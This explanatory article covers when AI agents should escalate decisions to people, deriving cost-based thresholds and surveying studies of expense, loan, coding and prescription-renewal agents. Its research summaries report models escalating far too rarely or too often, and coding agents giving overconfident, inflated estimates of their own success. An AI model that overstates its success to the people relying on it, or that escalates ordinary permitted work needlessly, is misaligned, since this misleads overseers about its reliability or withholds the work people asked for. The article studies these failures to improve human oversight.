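# When AI agents must hand decisions to people, and how AI and human accuracy are compared

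## How an escalation threshold is set

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions or makes decisions, beyond answering questions. Organisations use agents to pay invoices, moderate posts and answer customers, and many reserve some decisions for people. Escalation means passing a decision to a person before it takes effect, and the escalation rate is the share of cases the agent escalates. An agent saves people no work if it escalates everything, but all of its mistakes take effect if it escalates nothing. How much it should escalate depends on how often the agent is right, how often people are right about the same cases, and how much a mistake and a review each cost.

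### What sends a case to a person

An employer whose agent approves or refuses staff expense claims has three common ways of bringing in a person. It can set a rule for a type of action, such as requiring the agent to ask before it pays any claim above a set amount, however sure it is. It can have the agent refer claims to the finance team when its confidence is low, for example when a crumpled receipt leaves it unsure of the total. Or it can have someone check a random 2% of claims, usually after payment.

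Rules about the type of action figure prominently in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. One arrangement it describes leaves the agent to work alone until it fails or reaches a critical step, such as wiping a database or paying out more than a set limit, and only then requires a person's approval. In a looser arrangement people only observe, and may audit the agent's actions afterwards. Amazon Augmented AI, a review service from the cloud provider AWS, works with the other two triggers: customers choose a confidence threshold below which a prediction goes to a reviewer, or a percentage of predictions to send at random. (AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, but existing customers can go on using it.)

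Sampling finds mistakes that the other triggers let through. A missed escalation is a case that the agent decided wrongly and should have passed to a person. When the agent is confident and wrong, a confidence threshold doesn't catch the mistake, so only a check that ignores confidence can show how often this happens. AWS describes this use of sampling for its form-reading software, where the customer sends a fixed percentage of all forms to people, regardless of confidence score, to audit the model.

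The trigger is one part of an escalation path, the set of rules that determine which cases go to a person, who receives them, and what information, authority and time limit that person has. For expense claims, the path might send doubtful cases to a named finance officer, show her the receipt beside the agent's reading of it, let her approve, correct or refuse the claim, and give her two working days. The path must also specify what happens if she doesn't decide in time, because if the claim is then paid automatically, escalation has only delayed the payment. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, adds that the policy must state how competent the reviewer has to be and require a log of what she did.

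### The threshold when the reviewer is always right

The escalation threshold is the estimated probability of being correct below which the agent must escalate. To derive it, write $p$ for the agent's probability of being correct on the case in hand, $c_w$ for the cost of a wrong decision, and $c_l$ for the cost of a review (the l stands for labour). Assume for now that the reviewer never errs. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so acting costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average. Escalating costs $c_l$ every time. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

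$$c_l < (1-p)\,c_w, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

So the agent should act only when its probability of being correct exceeds $1 - c_l/c_w$. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold gives a lower expected cost than any other if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a review. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%; at twenty times, it is 95%. The threshold is much lower when review is expensive relative to errors. In a content-moderation experiment, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) puts the cost of a human review at about 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error. At that ratio, under the formula, the software would act on anything it rated more than 36% likely to be right.

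Now give the expense claims some numbers, invented for the purpose. A wrong decision costs the employer 100 and a review costs 5. Some claims are easy and some are hard, and the agent and the finance staff differ in how well they handle each kind:

| Claims | Share of all claims | Agent is right | People are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 97% | 90% |
| Hard | 20% | 72% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 92% | 88% |

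The percentages are accuracies, meaning the share of decisions that match an independent standard of correctness, such as a later outcome. Here, a thorough audit of every claim could supply that standard. With costs of 100 and 5, the threshold is 95%, so the agent acts on easy claims, where it is right 97% of the time, and escalates hard ones.

This rule is decades older than language models. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. Researchers now call the choice to withhold an answer the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets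 out the 1970 form of Chow's rule, in which the machine answers only when its probability of being right exceeds $1-c$, where an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$. If $c = 0.2$, the machine answers only when that probability exceeds 0.8. Replacing $c$ with $c_l/c_w$ gives the threshold above.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives ambiguity and novelty as two reasons a model may decline to make a prediction. A smudged 3 that could be an 8 is ambiguous, while a receipt in a script absent from the training data is novel. A confidence score may be a poor guide for such receipts, because the training data has no examples from which to estimate how often the model fails on them.

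### The threshold when the reviewer can be wrong

Chow's rule puts one fixed price on every rejection, whoever deals with the case afterwards. Real reviewers make mistakes, and more of them on some cases than on others. Let $h$ be the probability that the reviewer is right on the case in hand, and assume that a wrong decision costs the same whether the agent or the reviewer makes it. Escalating now costs $c_l$ for the review plus $(1-h)c_w$ for the errors that survive it. Escalation is cheaper when

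$$c_l + (1-h)\,c_w < (1-p)\,c_w, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < h - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

The threshold has dropped from $1 - c_l/c_w$ to $h - c_l/c_w$. This means a review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than $c_l/c_w$, which is five percentage points for the expense claims. People are right on 90% of easy claims, so the threshold is 85%, and the agent should act because it is right on 97%. On hard claims the threshold is 75%, and the agent should escalate because it is right on only 72%.

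The table below shows the results of each possible policy per 1,000 claims. The last row assumes that reviewers do worse on hard claims once they have seen the agent's answer, for reasons explained later.

| Policy | Wrong decisions | Reviews | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides everything | 80 | 0 | 8,000 | 92.0% |
| People decide everything | 120 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 88.0% |
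| Hard claims go to people who are right 80% of the time | 64 | 200 | 7,400 | 93.6% |
| Hard claims go to people who are right 74% of the time | 76 | 200 | 8,600 | 92.4% |

Sending the hard claims to people gives 93.6% accuracy. This is higher than either the agent or the people achieve alone, a result called complementarity.

The same formula appears in several places in different notation. Lonkar writes it with the error rate that remains after review, $1-h$, and points out that if the threshold is zero or less, review is not worthwhile at any level of confidence. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives it for a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one, so the "reviewer" is another model. Shaikh also allows the handover to happen partway through a task. The threshold then includes an extra term for the remaining work, because an agent with many steps left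 saves that effort by handing over early.

In learning to defer, the decision to pass a case on depends on who will receive it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits the idea to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*. They give the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is very inaccurate on the kind that lacks pigment. Under a reject option, the model would pass every such case to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at this kind, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example. In one of their simulations, the reviewer was less accurate overall than the model and especially erratic on some subgroups. They report that deferral to such reviewers can still improve the accuracy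 or fairness of the whole system. Because the reviewers were simulated, this supports the logic more than it predicts what a real finance team would do.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the rule case by case. When review costs nothing extra, the system with the fewest errors defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. If asking the expert costs extra, the term $c_l/c_w$ returns to the rule. They also argue that a model of limited capacity trained to do well on every case may end up mediocre both where the expert is strong and where the expert is weak. It is better to train the model to concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong and leave the rest to the expert. The employer in the example does not train the agent and only chooses a threshold, as is usual for a company that buys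 its model from someone else.

Later work extends learning to defer to settings with several experts. A threshold can be extended in the same way by calculating $h - c_l/c_w$ for each reviewer and using the highest value. Suppose the employer also has a tax specialist who is right on 90% of hard claims and costs 12 per claim. Her value is 78%, against 75% for the ordinary finance team, so the hard claims should go to her. The expected cost of a hard claim is 28 if the agent decides it, 25 if the finance team does and 22 if the specialist does.

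Suppose that a wrong decision costs 10,000 and a review still costs 5. With a reviewer who never errs, the threshold is 99.95%, and few agents could be shown to meet it. Demonstrating an error rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 independent test cases without a single error, by a formula that Lonkar gives. Nobody is likely to have that evidence for a rare action such as deleting a database, which is a fair argument for a flat rule that the agent must always ask. But with a reviewer who is right 98% of the time, the threshold is only 97.95%, and it never rises above the reviewer's accuracy, $h$, however costly an error is. On expected cost alone, high stakes therefore justify asking a person only if that person is more likely than the agent to be right, though an employer may still want a named person to answer for such decisions.

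### Why overall averages cannot set it

People do better than the agent on a fifth of the claims, but the overall averages in the bottom row of the first table don't show this. An employer who looked only at those averages, 92% for the agent and 88% for people, would let the agent decide everything. That costs 600 more per 1,000 claims than sending the hard ones to people.

The escalation statistics can also make a good policy look bad. An unnecessary escalation is a case passed to a person that the agent would have decided correctly. Of the 200 hard claims that the agent escalates, it would have decided 144 correctly, so 72% of its escalations are unnecessary. The policy still has the lowest cost of the four in the table, because a needless review costs 5 and an error costs 100. The 24 easy claims that the agent gets wrong are missed escalations, but with these figures, sending all the easy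 claims to people would cost more than the errors it prevented.

Employers also have a limited number of reviewers, so Lonkar adds a limit to the calculation, either on the share of cases that people can review or on the hours they have. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that cases should then be ranked by the gain from reviewing them (their review value) rather than by how likely the agent is to be wrong, because reviewers can do little about some errors. In the notation used here, that gain is $(h-p)c_w - c_l$. Suppose the riskiest claim is one that the agent and the finance officer each have a 50% chance of getting right. Reviewing it loses 5. A claim with the agent at 72% and the officer at 80% is less risky but worth reviewing. The practical difference between the two rankings may be modest. In the paper's own benchmark, they performed almost equally on one measure when reviewers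 could see 20% of answers. Ranking by review value did better on the other measure, but under the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

### What the agent's confidence has to be worth

This assumes that $p$ is known, but in practice the agent has to estimate it, and the estimate may be wrong. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent that overstates its chances by a constant amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. For the expense claims, a small bias can remove the whole benefit of review. If the agent reports 76% confidence on hard claims when it is right on 72% of them, it clears the 75% threshold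 and acts instead of escalating.

The reject option has long had the same problem. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes of answer. An employer could likewise set different thresholds for approvals and refusals. Shaikh concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule for routing cases. The evidence is a mathematical model with strong assumptions, a simulation, and one small trial on coding tasks that supported two of three predictions. The conclusion is therefore better treated as a reason to check calibration first than as a measured result.

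Besides being calibrated, an agent has to report lower confidence on hard claims than on easy ones. An agent that reported 92% confidence on every claim would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 92% of them, but it would never escalate anything under the thresholds of 85% and 75%. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) shows how much this can matter. A language model worked out which successive treatments each patient had received, and clinicians reviewed part of the output. When the clinicians took patients at random, they had to review 81.9% of a cohort before the remaining error fell to 5%. Starting with the patients on whom the model reported least confidence reduced this to 62.2%, and a selection method designed for the task reduced it to 44.6%. The full cohort had only 136 patients.

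### Measuring the reviewer, and why agreement is not accuracy

The other number in the formula, $h$, is easier to neglect because organisations tend to assume that a person's accuracy stays the same. That assumption can be wrong for two reasons. Reviewers mostly see hard cases, so their general record (88% in the example) overstates how well they will do. They also often see the agent's answer before giving their own, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking.

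Suppose that finance officers who see the agent's answer are right on 74% of hard claims, compared with 80% for officers working unaided. The threshold for hard claims falls to 74% minus 5%, or 69%. The agent, at 72%, is now above the threshold and should decide these claims itself. As the last row of the cost table shows, reviewers still remove four errors per 1,000 claims, which saves 400, but the 200 reviews cost 1,000. Review therefore loses money, even though people and agent together are still more accurate than people alone and, at 92.4%, slightly more accurate than the agent alone.

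An employer who put the reviewers' overall average into the formula would miss this. With 90% on easy claims and 74% on hard ones, the average is 86.8% and the threshold comes out at 81.8%, so the agent would keep escalating hard claims at a loss. The formula needs the reviewers' accuracy on the escalated cases themselves, measured under working conditions with the agent's answer on the screen. Escalating hard claims is worthwhile only if reviewers get at least 77% of them right. A sample of 200 hard claims measures that accuracy only to within about 5.5 points either way, which is too imprecise to distinguish 80% from 77%. Getting within 3 points takes about 700 claims.

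In the meantime, the employer can monitor override rates and response times, which IMDA suggests as a guard against automation bias. An override is a person's decision to depart from what the AI recommended. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The officers' accuracy could fall from 80% to 74%, for example, if they adopted the agent's answer on three quarters of hard claims and judged the rest themselves. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the agent's, unaided officers would agree with the agent on 63% of hard claims, and officers who copy would agree on 91%. Overrides would fall from about 74 to about 18 per 200 hard claims. An employer could mistake this drop for a sign that the agent has earned its reviewers' trust, even though the agent has not changed and the decisions have become less accurate.

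The agreement rate is the share of the agent's decisions that a human reviewer would also have made. It differs from accuracy because the agent and reviewer can make the same mistake. Lonkar proposes separating the two by measuring how often reviewers accept an output known to be wrong and how often they "correct" one that was right. In the example, copying officers make about 18 overrides, of which about 11 fix errors and 7 replace correct answers with wrong ones. To count these, someone has to establish the right answer independently of both the agent and the officer, at least for a sample.

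Sometimes nobody can check whether a decision was right. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, a gap known as selective labels. Other studies treat the human decision as the correct answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju do this when they test language models on recorded human choices, so the person is right by definition ($h = 1$). The accuracy they report is strictly an agreement rate, and a model that avoided a human mistake would score lower.

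## Language-model agents tested on recorded human decisions

The threshold formula gives the point at which an agent should ask a person. To find out when language models do ask, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight of them on real past cases. Each model made a prediction about a case, then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. The models were Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-397B from Alibaba, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, and Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Small 24B from Mistral.

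### A prediction, then a choice

The cases came from four sets of records. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender had approved a loan application, whether crud-workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, appears in an appendix.

Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and gave a prediction with a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. In most runs, the model also received an accuracy signal, a sentence drawn from a decision tree (a simple statistical model that sorts cases by their features). For a loan, the model might learn that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. This let the researchers see how escalation changed with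 accuracy when the model did not have to estimate that accuracy itself.

The paper summarises each model by its "implicit threshold", the accuracy at which the model would escalate half of cases. This is estimated by plotting the model's escalation rate against its accuracy for each group of cases and fitting a straight line. For example, a line that falls from 90% escalation at 60% accuracy to 30% escalation at 90% accuracy crosses 50% escalation at 80% accuracy, so the implicit threshold is 80%. The threshold is rough, because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

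### The thresholds the models used

All eight models escalated less when accuracy was higher, but the accuracy above which they usually acted varied greatly. The last column below applies the formula in reverse, assuming a reviewer who never errs. It shows how many times as bad as one review an error would have to be for the model's threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
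|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A low threshold means that the model acts readily. (The paper's introduction describes it the other way round, but its definitions and results support this reading.) These prompts mentioned no costs, so a threshold of 53% is no more a mistake than one of 91%, and each suits a different employer. No employer would want a threshold above 100%, because it means the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even when the model is always right.

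Neither model size nor model family predicted the escalation threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. An employer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get better predictions would also get an agent that escalates much less often, and might not notice the change until errors appeared.

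DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They took the model's escalation rate without the signal and found the accuracy that matched that rate on the curve measured with the signal. On the invented line above, a model that escalates 40% of cases without a signal has an implied accuracy estimate of 85%, so it counts as overconfident if it is right on only 78%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case group, or 66%. The method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy. A model might also escalate less because nothing in the prompt mentions the possibility of error, so the 66% is less direct evidence of overconfidence than a comparison of stated confidence with results.

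Averaging hid much of the error in the models' estimates of their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular groups of cases ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. Confidence also varied independently of caution. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest inferred estimate, 97%, but still escalated often because it had such a high threshold for deciding on its own.

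On the moral dilemmas, the six models tested escalated at least 68% of cases, with or without the signal. The researchers interpret this as appropriate uncertainty about questions that have no objectively correct answer. For most of the models, low accuracy could also explain it, and more simply. With the signal, their predictions matched people's choices only 61% to 70% of the time, well below their usual thresholds, so they would have escalated often anyway. Qwen3.5-9B, however, escalated 68% of dilemmas even though its accuracy of 61% was above its usual threshold of 56%.

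### Getting a model to follow the costs

Suppose a review costs 1 unit and an error costs 4. If the agent is right 60% of the time, acting costs $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ units on average and escalating costs 1, so it should escalate. At 90% accuracy, acting costs 0.4 units on average, so it should act. The two costs are equal at 75% accuracy.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used this cost ratio to test whether better prompts could improve the model's choice between acting and escalating. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when accuracy for that group of cases was below 75% and acted when it was above 75%.

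| Conditions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor stating the costs helped Qwen3.5-9B much on its own. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. With both, correct choices rose by almost 17 points. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and most with both. The runs with more reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so those figures are less precise.

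Fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) worked even better. Each example showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. Qwen3.5-9B then chose correctly every time on the standard wording, including on the film cases, which the researchers had left out of the training. The model could therefore learn the procedure and apply it to a new subject. The prompt supplied the accuracy, so the test didn't measure whether the model could tell when its own predictions were likely to be wrong.

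Without the signal, the fine-tuned model's score fell to about 84%. It still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. This hardly mattered at extreme cost ratios. At a ratio of 50, where one error counts as much as 50 reviews, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to escalation. At a ratio of 4, where an estimate of 75% or more leads the model to act, only 48% to 68% of its choices were correct. Most deployed agents also lack a reliable accuracy figure for each case.

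### What the human record can stand in for

"Correct" in these experiments means matching the record, and the cost calculation assumes that the person who receives an escalated case always gives the recorded answer. How reasonable this is depends on the task. A viewer is a good authority on which film she prefers, but a hotel clerk knows little more than the agent about whether a guest will cancel, so escalating a doubtful booking to him may not help. The loan records include any mistakes the lender made.

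Allowing for human error also changes which models look careless. Suppose loan officers are right 85% of the time, judged by an independent standard such as repayment. At a cost ratio of 4, the threshold would fall from 75% to 60%. Qwen3.5-9B, at 56%, would then be close to the best policy, and GPT-5-nano, at 91%, would be much too cautious. The models' own accuracy might also rise or fall under the new standard.

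### Confidence when nobody supplies the accuracy

Coding offers a better standard of correctness, because tests can show whether a program works. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three coding agents 100 difficult software tasks and had a second agent, running on the same model, estimate the chance of success. After reading the finished code, the estimating agents were far too optimistic:

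| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If an error costs four times as much as a review, an employer who believed the 77% success rate would let the agent act, expecting errors to cost an average of 0.92 per task, compared with 1 for a review. At the actual success rate of 22%, errors would cost an average of 3.12 per task.

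Lowering every estimate would correct the average but wouldn't identify the failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 50% by chance. For estimates made after the work was finished, the three models scored between 51% and 58%. A standard statistical correction removed almost all of GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error, but such a correction leaves the ranking of tasks unchanged. Because the estimates barely distinguish good code from bad, the corrected ones would probably be near 35% for most tasks, and a 75% threshold would send nearly every task to a person.

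Instructing the estimating agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed tasks that it rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. Estimates made before any code existed tended to sort successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, perhaps because plausible-looking code is reassuring. With only 100 tasks, neither difference in sorting was statistically significant.

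### Whether models act on their own doubts

An agent also has to act on its confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or abstain on exam-style questions, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. As the penalty rose from 0.1 points to 100, the best policy changed from answering almost everything to answering only when at least 99% sure, but the models went on answering nearly every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) had similarly reported that leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time under severe penalties while getting more than 10% of answers wrong.

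Wang and colleagues then decided whether each model should answer by applying the threshold to its stated confidence themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004 on their scale. But none of the ten reached zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The method still relies on the models' stated confidence, which is much too high.

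GPT-5-nano was also one of the more cautious models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including the subject, the supplied accuracy figure and the offer of a person to take over, so an employer can't assume that a threshold measured in one setting will hold in another, even for the same model.

Newer models have not clearly solved this. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which could not properly be answered because they contained a false premise or lacked information. The scoring penalized wrong answers more on some questions than on others. It also penalized refusing an answerable question, to represent the customer support or other help the user would then need. The overall score runs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best.

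| Model | Right on answerable questions | Refused when it should | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered many more questions correctly than GPT-5 but scored slightly lower, because it also answered more of those it should have refused. Extra reasoning similarly raised the share of correct answers and lowered the share of proper refusals in all four models that Lei and colleagues tested with it. The overall score rose for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, and fell for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. This is consistent with the result for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned without being told the costs.

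In three of the four models tested, a prompt asking the model to judge the risk of each question before answering helped less than a simple hint about refusing. GPT-5-mini had responded well when a prompt stated the ratio of costs, but here it had to work out how serious a mistake would be.

UtilityBench has its own weaknesses as a guide to escalation. Language models supplied the cost estimates, and their ranking of the questions correlated at 0.71 with a ranking by human annotators on a sample of 1,500. Half the questions call for refusal, which favours cautious models, and the ranking of the models changes substantially if needless refusals are penalised heavily enough. Refusing is also not always the same as escalating. *READY or Not* (2026), which studies agents that judge business cases, separates a verdict of "indeterminate" from the decision to send a case to a person, because the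 evidence may be inconclusive. In its tests, indeterminate verdicts were right 49% of the time and definite ones 76%. Separating the two did not reduce human review in those tests, since a policy that used only the confidence signal sent 53.0% of cases to a person on average, against 48.9% for a policy that sent every indeterminate verdict.

### Escalating partway through a task

An agent that works for many steps could ask for help before it finishes. To do so usefully, it needs an estimate that improves as it goes. Shaikh proposes a Bayesian method, in which the agent starts from its general success rate and revises it with each piece of evidence:

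$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\lambda(e_s).$$

Here $p_0$ is the usual success rate and $p_t$ is the estimate after $t$ steps. The evidence $e_s$ might be how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. The term $\lambda(e_s)$ is positive if that evidence appeared more often in past successes than in past failures, and negative if it appeared less often. The agent learns these weights from past attempts with known results.

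Waiting for more evidence has value because the next step may resolve the uncertainty. In Shaikh's simulation, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each step, and the stronger model that takes over is right 90% of the time. At the last of 40 steps, the threshold for finishing alone is $0.90 - 0.15 = 0.75$. At the first step, the penalties for the 39 remaining steps raise it to 0.828. The weaker model's usual success rate is 0.60, so a rule that compares handing over now with finishing alone hands over 62% of tasks at the first step and 68% in total. A rule that also considers waiting for more evidence hands over 40% of tasks and gets more tasks right.

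In the trial with real models, a small coding model could hand any of 257 programming tasks to a larger one. The handover decision used a fixed threshold, so the trial did not test the rule that accounts for the value of waiting. Handing over early reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens (the word fragments a model writes) than letting the small model finish first. The larger model solved 81% of all the tasks but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the small model failed, so its overall accuracy overstated how often it could succeed where the small model had failed.

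Shaikh's estimate became better at separating successes from failures as the work went on, but the stated estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected partway through did not reliably improve in this way. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, though it fell for successful and failed attempts alike. An employer who stepped in whenever the estimate dropped would interrupt good work about as readily as bad. The difference between the two studies may arise because measurements taken from inside a model contain information missing from its stated confidence, although the models and tasks also differed. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports supporting evidence from three fairly small models working on command-line, database and Python tasks, where predictions based on the models'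 internal states outperformed those based on the text they generated. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to those states.

How much of an agent's work is passed on can also affect how well the recipient does. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) measured coding tasks that a cheap model began and a stronger one finished. When the stronger model received the full history, it recovered only 47% of its quality advantage in a pair of Claude models and 36% in a pair of GPT-5.6 models. For the Claude pair, starting again with the stronger model cost less and solved more tasks. Shortening the history raised the recovered share to as much as 64% for the Claude pair and 84% for the GPT-5.6 pair. People may react differently to half-finished work, but giving them everything the agent did could cause a similar problem.

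Sometimes the agent needs only one missing fact. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this by removing or obscuring three to five pieces of critical information in each task and letting the agent ask a simulated person for them. The simulated person answers only questions about something that is actually missing, so an agent can't do well by asking vaguely for help. Knowing what to ask is a different skill from estimating the chance of success, since an agent might rightly doubt that it will succeed and still not know what to ask.

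### Sending part of a case to a person

Reviewers' time can also go to part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and a rule chose which aspects a person should judge as well. Under their linear model, the value of asking about aspect $j$ is proportional to

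$$\beta_j^2 \times \operatorname{Var}(H_j^{\perp}),$$

where $H_j^{\perp}$ is the part of the human judgment that the AI scores cannot predict, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that part bears on the final score. If the AI always marks clarity one point too high but ranks papers as people do, asking a person about clarity adds nothing, because a fixed correction will do. If the AI gives nearly every paper the same mark for originality and people don't, a person's view is worth having.

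The language models could not have judged the papers alone. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected, or 96.4%. But people needed to judge only three aspects of each paper, which were always whether the evidence supported the claims, originality, and significance. Combined with the model's scores on all ten aspects, these human judgments predicted the average reviewer's score with a typical error of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.481 for human judgments on all ten. Choosing the aspects on which the AI and people were expected to disagree most worked considerably worse.

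These results are probably optimistic. No reviewer took part in the experiment; a language model extracted the human judgments from old reviews, and the target was the average of the scores in those same reviews. When Tan and colleagues took the judgments from one reviewer and the target from the others, three aspects still recovered 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten provided. This comparison also gives some indication of the human error that "Act or Escalate?" leaves out. One reviewer's judgments on all ten aspects missed the average score by about 0.7 points, and combining only two of those judgments with the AI's scores usually gave a slightly smaller error.

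The rule never assigned the ethics judgment to a person. Fewer than 4% of the old reviews discussed ethics, so the human judgments hardly varied and the formula gave them almost no value. Tan and colleagues recommend that the conference decide in advance which aspects people must always judge, regardless of the formula. Always having a person judge ethics took one extra question per paper and barely changed the prediction error.

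## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

The models in those experiments judged old cases, so their mistakes affected nobody. In Utah, an AI agent handles real patients' requests to renew prescriptions for medicines they already take. Doctronic, a health-technology company, runs the agent under a contract it signed with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025. The office can adjust how existing rules apply to an AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The service began in December 2025 at $4 a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

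At first, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The contract allows a later stage in which physicians check only 5% to 10% of renewals. The case for moving to that stage depends largely on how often physicians agree with the agent, so it matters who those physicians are and how many cases they have reviewed.

### From request to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, a signed contract despite its title, describes how a patient requests a renewal. A patient with high blood pressure who has run out of lisinopril refills, for example, opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside checking service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers. If it can't, it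 gives her a technical-support email address and stops. No physician sees the case, so the software has refused the request rather than escalated it.

If the label matches, the agent looks up her record in Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If the record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the agent sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, whether she has side effects, and what else she takes. It also asks about allergies, new symptoms and recent illness, and whether she has had the lab tests the drug requires. Then it compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case.

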